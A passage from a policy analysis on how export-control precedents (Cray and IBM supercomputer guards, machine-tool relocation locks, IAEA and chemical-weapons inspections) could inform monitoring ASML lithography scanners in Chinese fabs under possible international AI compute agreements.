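The Americans evidently kept a close watch anyway. According to NDTV, Cray "used to sit and guard the machine", and Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine was under direct US security until 1994. Neither account describes the guards' daily work. The guards may have controlled who used the computer without operating it, which would fit the concessions of 1986.

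One incident suggests that the guards made a difference. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes a 1992 Times of India report that aeronautical engineers were turned away when they asked to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness", and Cray cited the same articles as evidence that its safeguards worked. But the engineers had said openly what they wanted, so the incident doesn't show whether the guards would have noticed a missile calculation hidden among the weather jobs.

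India was less accommodating about a second Cray. Around 1990, the company built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and a two-year dispute followed over how to prevent its use in weapons work. The US government proposed placing Cray representatives at the institute too, but India objected, according to *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, a newsletter item reposted by Halan (1993). India pulled out of the deal in December 1992. The computer stayed at Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where the company used its internal components to test replacement parts.

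Differences between the two sites may explain the different outcomes. A weather centre runs a few well-known programs, so a guard seldom interferes with the work. A research institute has many users whose projects keep changing, and a guard would have had to question their work all the time. A plant that makes a few chips for home appliances is more like the weather centre, while SMIC, which makes chips for many customers, is more like the institute.

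Cray complained that the US government had created a competitor. India had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, and by 1993 the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore, though far behind Cray's best. Earlier American refusals are a likelier cause than the monitors. The first Param came out in October 1991 after up to three years of work, so India had probably started before the dispute over the Bangalore machine began. India also remained interested in American machines after building the Param. Martin and Raghuram report that in 1996 even the country's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray.

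By the same logic, a reporting condition on scanner servicing could not be the reason Shanghai Aishengna exists, because Aishengna was already starting production in July 2026.

### IBM's log reader in Beijing

The closest precedent for an ASML engineer in a Chinese fab is Zaphiris Christidis, whom IBM sent to China to tune supercomputers for the national weather service. He told The Next Platform that he became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman" because the US export licence for one of these machines required an American citizen to check its logs, and he was already there.

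The logs recorded each program's name and how long it ran, among other things. Christidis could not rely on the names, because nobody running a bomb simulation would label it as one. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application, compiled statistics and sent a report to IBM's office in Washington, which passed it to the government. Officials from the US embassy, and occasionally the Defense Department, came to ask him what he thought. He says nothing ever looked remotely suspicious.

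Christidis was well qualified to judge because he had spent years speeding up weather programs on these machines and knew how they should behave, much as an engineer who maintains a scanner knows how often its overlay normally needs correcting. But his employer, IBM, sold the computers and handled his reports before the government saw them. A finding of misuse could have lost IBM further sales. There is no sign that IBM changed a report or pressured him, but the arrangement would have made either fairly easy.

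His clean record may also be weak evidence about Chinese weapons research. The Next Platform points out that a government would be unlikely to run secret calculations on an American machine. China had supercomputers of its own. Similarly, a fab with something to hide can use a scanner it maintains itself.

Some of the conditions he worked under would be hard to repeat. His work predates China's 2021 data law. American rules have also changed since the supercomputer licence put a US citizen in the Chinese computer room. The October 2022 rules removed many Americans from advanced Chinese fabs.

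### Safeguards in Israel, and a supplier under investigation

In November 1994 the US approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against such sales, reported in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* that some of the universities' scientists had worked on nuclear weapons and missiles. It also reported that Cray said its staff would have access to the machine at all times, but admitted they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it. A Cray spokesman said the US could ask the Israeli government for a copy of any large calculation that looked suspicious.

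An American official who opposed the sale called these conditions "a fig leaf". Israel could use the machine to design aircraft, and even an expert would find it nearly impossible to distinguish those airflow calculations from missile work with enough certainty to support a diplomatic protest. Someone monitoring scanners would face the same problem if the wafer count were ambiguous.

The safeguards could also disappear when the rules changed. US officials had voted against selling Israel another computer because its site was closed to American staff. The US then raised the speed above which computers required a security plan, and the sale went through even though the site was still closed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. A reporting condition in a scanner licence would likewise last only as long as the scanner needed a licence.

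Sometimes the supplier itself came under suspicion. IBM installed a computer in India under licence in 1994 and upgraded it twice in 1997, making it about four times as fast. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that IBM had no licence for the upgrades and that US customs officers opened an investigation. The people best placed to notice an unlicensed upgrade were those who had carried it out. For the same reason, a monitor could not rely on ASML alone to report changes that its own engineers make to a scanner.

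The monitoring duties later moved from the suppliers to their customers. Under the standard plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the customer's security staff check the programs and logs, keep records for at least two years and report breaches to the supplier. American officials may inspect at short notice. One likely reason for the shift is that there were too many machines to guard. Johnston notes that desktop computers of the 1990s could match the supercomputers of the 1980s. This problem has not arisen with scanners, because their supply remains small and they still need expert care.

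US officials also completed 104 on-site checks of exported computers in the 1998 fiscal year and found nothing wrong, according to *Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In another check, not yet finished, officials found two computers that may have been diverted to a military user, and the Commerce Department began an investigation. Officials had yet to check 286 more exports, nearly two-thirds of them to China, which had resisted such visits until June 1998.

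### Machine tools that stop when moved

Machine tools cost far less than supercomputers, so a guard is expensive relative to the machine's price. They are also often resold. In December 2007 the Japanese toolmaker Yamazaki Mazak announced that it was fitting a relocation detector to every new machine, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). Mazak wanted to prevent resale to countries and businesses barred under American and Japanese export laws. It expected some customers to dislike the device.

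The check works in roughly these steps:

1. A detector in the machine registers a move. In some designs, strong vibration also sets it off, as the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) explains.
2. The machine stops working.
3. The owner contacts the maker and explains where the machine is and who will use it.
4. The maker decides whether export rules allow that user and place.
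5. If they do, the maker releases the machine.

The last step differs between companies. Mazak gives the owner a unique pass code, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*. DMG MORI, another large toolmaker, uses satellite positioning. Its authorised export control staff must register the machine's new location before it will run, according to DMG MORI's *Export control*. The company says the device also guards against diversion after a customer goes bankrupt, when creditors may sell the machines to anyone.

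Outsiders can't easily judge how well the locks work. A buyer who can't start a smuggled machine has no reason to complain in public, and the maker has little reason to advertise that one of its machines reached a forbidden plant. A skilled buyer could try to replace the control system or feed the detector a false position. If that worked, the maker wouldn't know, because it learns about a move only when the owner asks for help.

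A lock would help most with scanners that a fab maintains itself, because the lock doesn't depend on a service contract. If locks stopped nine in ten of the scanners that a fab secretly moved, the fab would have to ask ASML for help with the stopped scanners or leave them idle. Visits would still be useful, since an engineer might notice that someone had tampered with a lock.

ASML would struggle to fit locks to scanners already in China. Each scanner would need a visit and the fab's consent, and a manager worried about a remote shutdown would be unlikely to agree. Under the MATCH Act as introduced, unlocking a scanner after a move might also count as servicing, in which case ASML would need a licence to restart a machine that a fab had moved legally.

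A lock also provides no information about use. A machine tool that never leaves its declared factory can make missile parts there.

### How scanner engineers compare

| Case | Had the host agreed? | Who paid the monitors? | What followed a suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray at India's weather centre | Yes, the two governments signed an agreement | Probably Cray | Engineers who asked to do military work did not get access |
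| IBM at China's weather service | The customer accepted it with the licence | IBM | The engineer found nothing to report |
| Cray at Israeli universities | Yes, with a promise not to misuse the machine | Probably Cray | The US could ask Israel for a copy of the calculation |
| Locked machine tools | The buyer did, by buying the machine | The toolmaker | The machine stays locked |
| Scanner engineers in China now | No | The toolmaker, partly from the fab's service fees | No fixed procedure |

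Consent is the largest difference. Christidis could read a Chinese government computer's logs and discuss them with American officials because everyone knew this was his job. An ASML engineer who did the same with a scanner's wafer counts could go to prison. But India and the US needed about two years to agree on one computer for forecasting rain, and China would have far more at stake in an agreement on several hundred scanners.

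The supplier normally paid its own staff to do the monitoring, so it could reassign anyone who caused trouble. One of the 1996 conditions tried to address this by having an independent consultant audit the computer's use every quarter. The customer would pay for the audits, but the governments of both the exporting and the importing country had to approve the consultant. For scanners, a consultant approved by both the Dutch and Chinese governments could similarly compare ASML's service records with the fab's declarations, and neither company could appoint a more lenient one by itself.

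The cost of monitoring was a stronger objection for computers than it is for scanners. In The Washington Post (1990), Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, argued that flying inspectors to Brazil several times a year would soon cost more than IBM's profit on a planned $400,000 sale of computer parts to the aircraft maker Embraer. American taxpayers would pay for the inspections, he added. An NXT:1980i scanner costs about €65 million by the CTS estimate, and ASML's engineers already visit many of these machines. An extra hour at each of 15 visits a year would add about two working days annually.

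The supercomputer plans also specified in advance what the supplier had to do if it became suspicious and what the customer could lose. Scanner engineers have no such instructions. American law may require ASML to stop servicing an illegally obtained scanner, so ASML would have to report its suspicion before ending service. The verifying body would then learn of the problem while an engineer could still go back and inspect the machine.

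Finally, customers in these cases accepted a guard or a lock to get a machine they did not yet have. Chinese fabs already have their scanners, so for those machines a government can withhold only parts, upgrades and skilled repairs. It has more leverage over new sales. The Dutch government could make a relocation lock and regular wafer counts conditions of the export licence for the next NXT:1980i. If the MATCH Act ends those sales, it will also end the chance to set such conditions.

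## How field service differs from formal inspection

The guards on Cray's supercomputers and the person who read logs for IBM in Beijing worked for the companies that had sold the machines. A formal inspector, by contrast, works for an international body under a treaty that sets out what they may see, measure and report.

The best-known example of formal inspection is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The model text for these checks is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a council of member states, asked the director general to use it as the basis for negotiating safeguards agreements with states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons.

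China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so they let the IAEA into civil facilities only by choice. But both must accept inspectors in ordinary chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The convention may be the closer precedent for a fab, because a chemical plant is also a commercial factory with trade secrets and many lawful products.

### The two compared

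| Point | Formal inspection under INFCIRC/153 | Field service |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The state signs for all its peaceful nuclear activities | The fab signs for the scanners it chooses |
| Declaration | The state lists its material and describes each plant | None |
| Access | Agreed points in each plant, and more after consultation | Wherever the job and the badge allow |
| Measurement | Inspectors take their own measurements | Engineers measure what the repair requires |
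| Choice of person | The agency proposes, the state may refuse | The toolmaker assigns, the fab may object |
| Legal protection | Immunity for official work | None |
| Secrets | The agency may not tell other states | The toolmaker's government can demand its records |
| Time on site | As little as the task allows | As much as the machine needs |
| After a discrepancy | Questions, further inspection, then the Board | No fixed procedure |

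The most important difference is the state's declaration. A state sends the IAEA a report on all its nuclear material within a month or so of its safeguards agreement taking effect, and then reports changes monthly. It also gives the location, capacity and general layout of each plant. For scanners, the equivalent would be a list of serial numbers and bays, with a new report whenever a machine moved. An empty bay would then count as a discrepancy because the state had declared a scanner there. A field service engineer can compare the bay only with ASML's records, and a fab doesn't have to explain to ASML why it moved a scanner it owns.

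On a routine visit, inspectors may see only the plant's records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance, and state officials may accompany them. A resident ASML engineer who walks through the cleanroom every night could easily see more. But the fab can change which areas the engineer's badge opens whenever it likes, while a state cannot remove a strategic point on its own.

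At those points, inspectors can take their own measurements and check the plant's instruments. If the state has agreed, they can also install cameras and apply seals that reveal tampering. INFCIRC/153 forbids them to operate the plant, so an inspector who wanted to read a scanner's wafer counter would have to ask the fab's staff to display it, whereas an ASML engineer displays it as part of the job.

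The material balance is probably the nuclear inspection method that would help most in a fab. Inspectors compare what enters and leaves a defined area with what remains inside, and report the difference as "material unaccounted for". The state can ask for a separate area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what crosses its boundary without inspecting the step itself.

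An inspector counting blank wafers at the door would catch a kind of cheating that wafer counters miss. In the earlier example, a fab secretly made 7 nm wafers and kept its counters in line with its declaration, but it used 170,000 blank wafers instead of 240,000. The inspector would find the 70,000-wafer shortfall without seeing any masks.

Inspectors normally announce their visits. INFCIRC/153 requires a week's notice for most routine inspections and 24 hours for plants with the most sensitive material, though the IAEA may also make some visits unannounced. A fab could not bring back a missing scanner and get it running within a week, but it could easily finish a batch of undeclared wafers and load an ordinary recipe.

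### Who goes in, and who learns what they saw

The IAEA tells the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can also object to an inspector later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's Board takes up the matter. A fab can presumably ask ASML to replace an engineer, but nobody outside the two companies would hear of it.

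Accepted inspectors have immunity for their official work, which would remove the legal danger that engineers in China face. A treaty could extend this immunity to engineers, but China would be very unlikely to grant it to its own citizens.

Formal inspection may protect a fab's secrets better than field service does, so a Chinese fab could reasonably prefer it. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, except for specific information that the Board needs. It must also be ready to study sensitive plant designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies away. ASML also promises its customers confidentiality, but Dutch officials can demand its service records, and the Netherlands exchanges export control information with the United States.

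### What engineers have that inspectors lack

Field service engineers spend far more time on site than inspectors do. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to the minimum needed, and for a reactor it allows 50 inspector-days a year (one-sixth of a 300-day "man-year"). In the earlier example, an ASML engineer attended a single scanner in China on 24 days a year. At that rate, a fab with 20 scanners would get 480 engineer-days a year, nearly ten times the reactor's allowance.

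They also know the machine well enough to notice a swapped lens or wafer stage, which an inspector without their training would probably miss.

Fabs welcome vendor field service engineers. If an inspector stopped a scanner for an hour to check its lens, the fab would lose €60,000, at €1,000 a minute. An engineer can make the same check while the scanner is already down for repair. Fabs would probably stop welcoming the engineers if they filed many unfavourable reports.

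*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but calls it labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. For scanners, the objection about continuous monitoring holds, but the one about labour looks weak. Assume that China's 343 immersion scanners are in 40 fabs, and that two inspectors spend two days in each fab four times a year. They would make 160 visits a year and work 640 inspector-days, or a little over two man-years as the IAEA counts them, excluding travel and office work. By comparison, the IAEA made about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

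States would therefore not need ASML's engineers just to save on inspectors. The engineers are valuable because they are skilled and are in the fab on many days when no inspector is.

### A scanner missing from its bay

Suppose that China has declared an immersion scanner in bay 14 of a fab, and the fab secretly moves it to a building that nobody has declared. If an agreement copied the IAEA's procedure, the case would go roughly like this:

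1. Inspectors compare the bays with the declaration and find bay 14 empty. If they come every 13 weeks, this happens six and a half weeks after the move, on average.
2. They check whether the fab's records show a move and whether the state reported one.
3. The verifying body asks the state to explain, and the state has to answer.
4. If the state says that the scanner is in storage or at another fab, inspectors go there and read the serial number. If this takes them beyond their routine access, the verifying body and the state consult first, and the state has to agree.
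5. If the state refuses, the governing board can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it without delay.
6. If the scanner is still missing, the board can find that it is unable to verify compliance. The IAEA's Board can then report the matter to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The state can take most disputes about the agreement to an arbitration tribunal, but it can't use the tribunal to overturn a finding like the one in step 6. Before making such a finding, the board must give the state every reasonable chance to offer reassurance.

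With field service alone, a resident engineer could notice the empty bay on the next shift, which may be sooner than an inspector would. The engineer asks a technician, who says the company sold the scanner. If there was a work order, the engineer closes it and notes that the machine was unavailable. Someone at ASML may update the records and ask who the new owner is, since the owner might want a service contract, but the fab can decline to say. Nobody looks for the scanner or tells a government that it is gone. If the fab has no resident team and cancelled its service contract before moving the scanner, no engineer comes.

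Inspectors can detect a missing scanner regardless of who maintains it. If a fab moved only scanners it maintained itself, vendor service visits would not reveal the move. But two inspections would take place in the following 26 weeks, and if each had a 95 percent chance of detecting the empty bay, the chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 percent.

The formal procedure can still end without an answer. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium. The agency asked for a special inspection of two waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council that April. The agency never established how much plutonium the country had made, but governments at least knew that they could not rely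 on its declaration.

### Sites outside the declaration

INFCIRC/153 works best at declared plants. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this failure led governments to strengthen the system considerably. According to a later IAEA booklet, the agency should also provide credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. To do this, the agency wants every state to adopt an "additional protocol", an agreement that gives it more access and information. States with a protocol also accept inspections at declared plants on two hours' notice.

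The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on access by letting any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much the inspectors see, but it cannot refuse the visit. The convention's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote. No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because the accuser risks being wrong in public.

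A right to demand access to other buildings would matter for undeclared scanners, because field service engineers never get work orders for them. An inspector with that right could demand to see the building across the street from a fab if a government had reason to suspect it.

### What AI-agreement proposals say about fabs

Baker's plan is the most detailed early one for fabs, though he offers it to illustrate what nuclear methods could do, not as a policy suggestion. States would declare their chip-making machines, and instruments on the machines or their power supply would record production levels. Permanent monitors at the gates would watch for machine parts going in and chips coming out. Inspectors would search for undeclared machines and secret rooms, and would watch states destroy retired machines. Watching the destruction would be useful because outsiders otherwise have to rely on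 a company's word, as they do for what happened to ASML's 26 decommissioned EUV machines.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of scanners. Inspectors could also sample half-finished chips to check for any features an agreement requires. Wasil and colleagues concede that a fab could conceal some of its capacity.

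*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fab inspections as highly feasible and possible within a year. It rates tracking the supply chain's materials and equipment, including EUV machines, as moderately feasible within one to three years. That estimate covers everything from raw materials to cleanroom components. Tracking only the EUV machines should be quicker, because there are few of them and ASML already has a list.

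*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves the methods for monitoring fabs to an undrafted annex. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but each sale of chip-making equipment would need the consensus of the governing council, because a fab can keep producing chips for many years after a country leaves the agreement.

All three later proposals use EUV machines as their example of equipment to look for or track. That makes sense for TSMC, but an agreement that tracked only EUV machines would miss the immersion scanners that Chinese fabs use for AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips as an agreement's limits tighten, which would be a natural time to add immersion scanners. For a fab that has to close altogether, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*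 (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring, which don't require an engineer or inspector inside.

None of these proposals appears to give toolmakers' service engineers a role. Wasil and colleagues list contractors among the people who might blow the whistle on a secret facility, and an ASML engineer could be one, but Chinese law makes that kind of secret reporting very dangerous. Baker would monitor what suppliers sell to fabs but does not discuss what the suppliers' staff see there. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest to giving suppliers a role. It proposes working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, whose software chip designers depend on, to ensure that customers do not use the software in breach of an agreement.

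One likely reason for the omission is that these authors assume an agreement already exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly assumes substantial political will, and a state with that much will can simply let inspectors in. Engineers' access is more useful in the years before such an agreement, or under a weaker one that does not provide for inspectors.

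### How the IAEA uses information from suppliers

The IAEA gets information from suppliers, mostly through their governments. Under an additional protocol, a state reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including where the customer intends to use it. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. This lets the agency check the customer's declaration against the supplier's sale without anyone from the supplier entering the customer's plant.

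After a black market in centrifuge technology run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed in 2004, the agency also began asking companies, through their governments, to report suspicious enquiries voluntarily. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was stricter and, according to Baker, required Iran to get UN Security Council approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases.

In each case, the supplier provides information about orders and deliveries. There seems to be no public example of the IAEA collecting what a supplier's technicians notice while repairing equipment in a customer's plant.

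### Checking toolmakers' records against declarations

The same approach would work for scanners, and this combination would be the easiest to arrange because no engineer in China would have to report anything. Suppose China declares 330 immersion scanners, toolmakers' records show 343 deliveries, and 322 serial numbers appear on both lists.

| Serial number appears on | Scanners | Possible reasons |
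|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 322 | The declaration is correct, or the scanner has moved since |
| Toolmakers' records only | 21 | Stripped for parts, sold abroad or hidden |
| China's declaration only | 8 | Bought second-hand abroad, or made in China |

The verifying body would have 29 scanners to ask about. It would also learn of self-maintained scanners, which service visits miss, because ASML knows which machines it delivered even if its engineers never see them again. The records cannot show whether a scanner is still at its declared location, so inspectors would have to visit a sample. The method would also do little to check Shanghai Aishengna's output, because China would control both the maker's records and the declaration.

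### Inspectors on service visits

An inspector could join an engineer on a scheduled service. The engineer would display the scanner's serial number, wafer counter and lens values, and the inspector would record them. The fab would lose no extra production, and the person reporting would have immunity. Installation and relocation are the best occasions, because ASML then measures the values that later identify the scanner. The draft treaty on superintelligence requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so that inspectors can watch. States could apply the same rule to scanners.

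An inspector who only accompanied vendor engineers would never see a scanner that the fab maintains itself, and the fab would choose the date of every visit. The verifying body would therefore need its own right to enter. It could also use seals to monitor the scanners between visits. The draft treaty quotes IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. A seal across the points where a scanner is fixed to the floor would show that someone had moved it, regardless of who maintained it.

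The verifying body could also hire former ASML engineers as inspectors. A dozen would be plenty if inspecting China's immersion scanners takes only a little over two man-years of fieldwork. China could reject individual inspectors, and it might reject all former ASML staff if it believed the story about the company's offer to Washington.

For large fabs, a permanent inspector would come closest to an engineer's constant presence. The draft treaty cites a domestic precedent from the US, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant.

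### Service visits that lead to inspections

Inspectors could also use an engineer's report to decide where to go. If a resident engineer recorded on a Monday that bay 14 was empty, and the verifying body gave a week's notice on Tuesday, inspectors could arrive about eight days after the report instead of waiting for the next quarterly visit. The IAEA already follows up voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies in a similar way.

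The fab would soon work out who had reported the bay, however, and could end the service contract. To make this less likely, the verifying body could act on events that involve no judgment by the engineer, such as a cancelled contract or 26 weeks without contact. It could also choose many of its inspections at random. If it made 160 visits a year and only five followed a service report, a fab could not tell whether a report had prompted its visit.

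States could adopt all of this in stages. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and that nonproliferation checks covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. For scanners, states could begin with toolmakers' delivery records, then let inspectors join service visits, and later let them enter fabs alone. The second stage is possible only while engineers still visit Chinese fabs. If Washington refused the servicing licences that the reported compromise on the MATCH Act would require, inspectors would have few visits to join.
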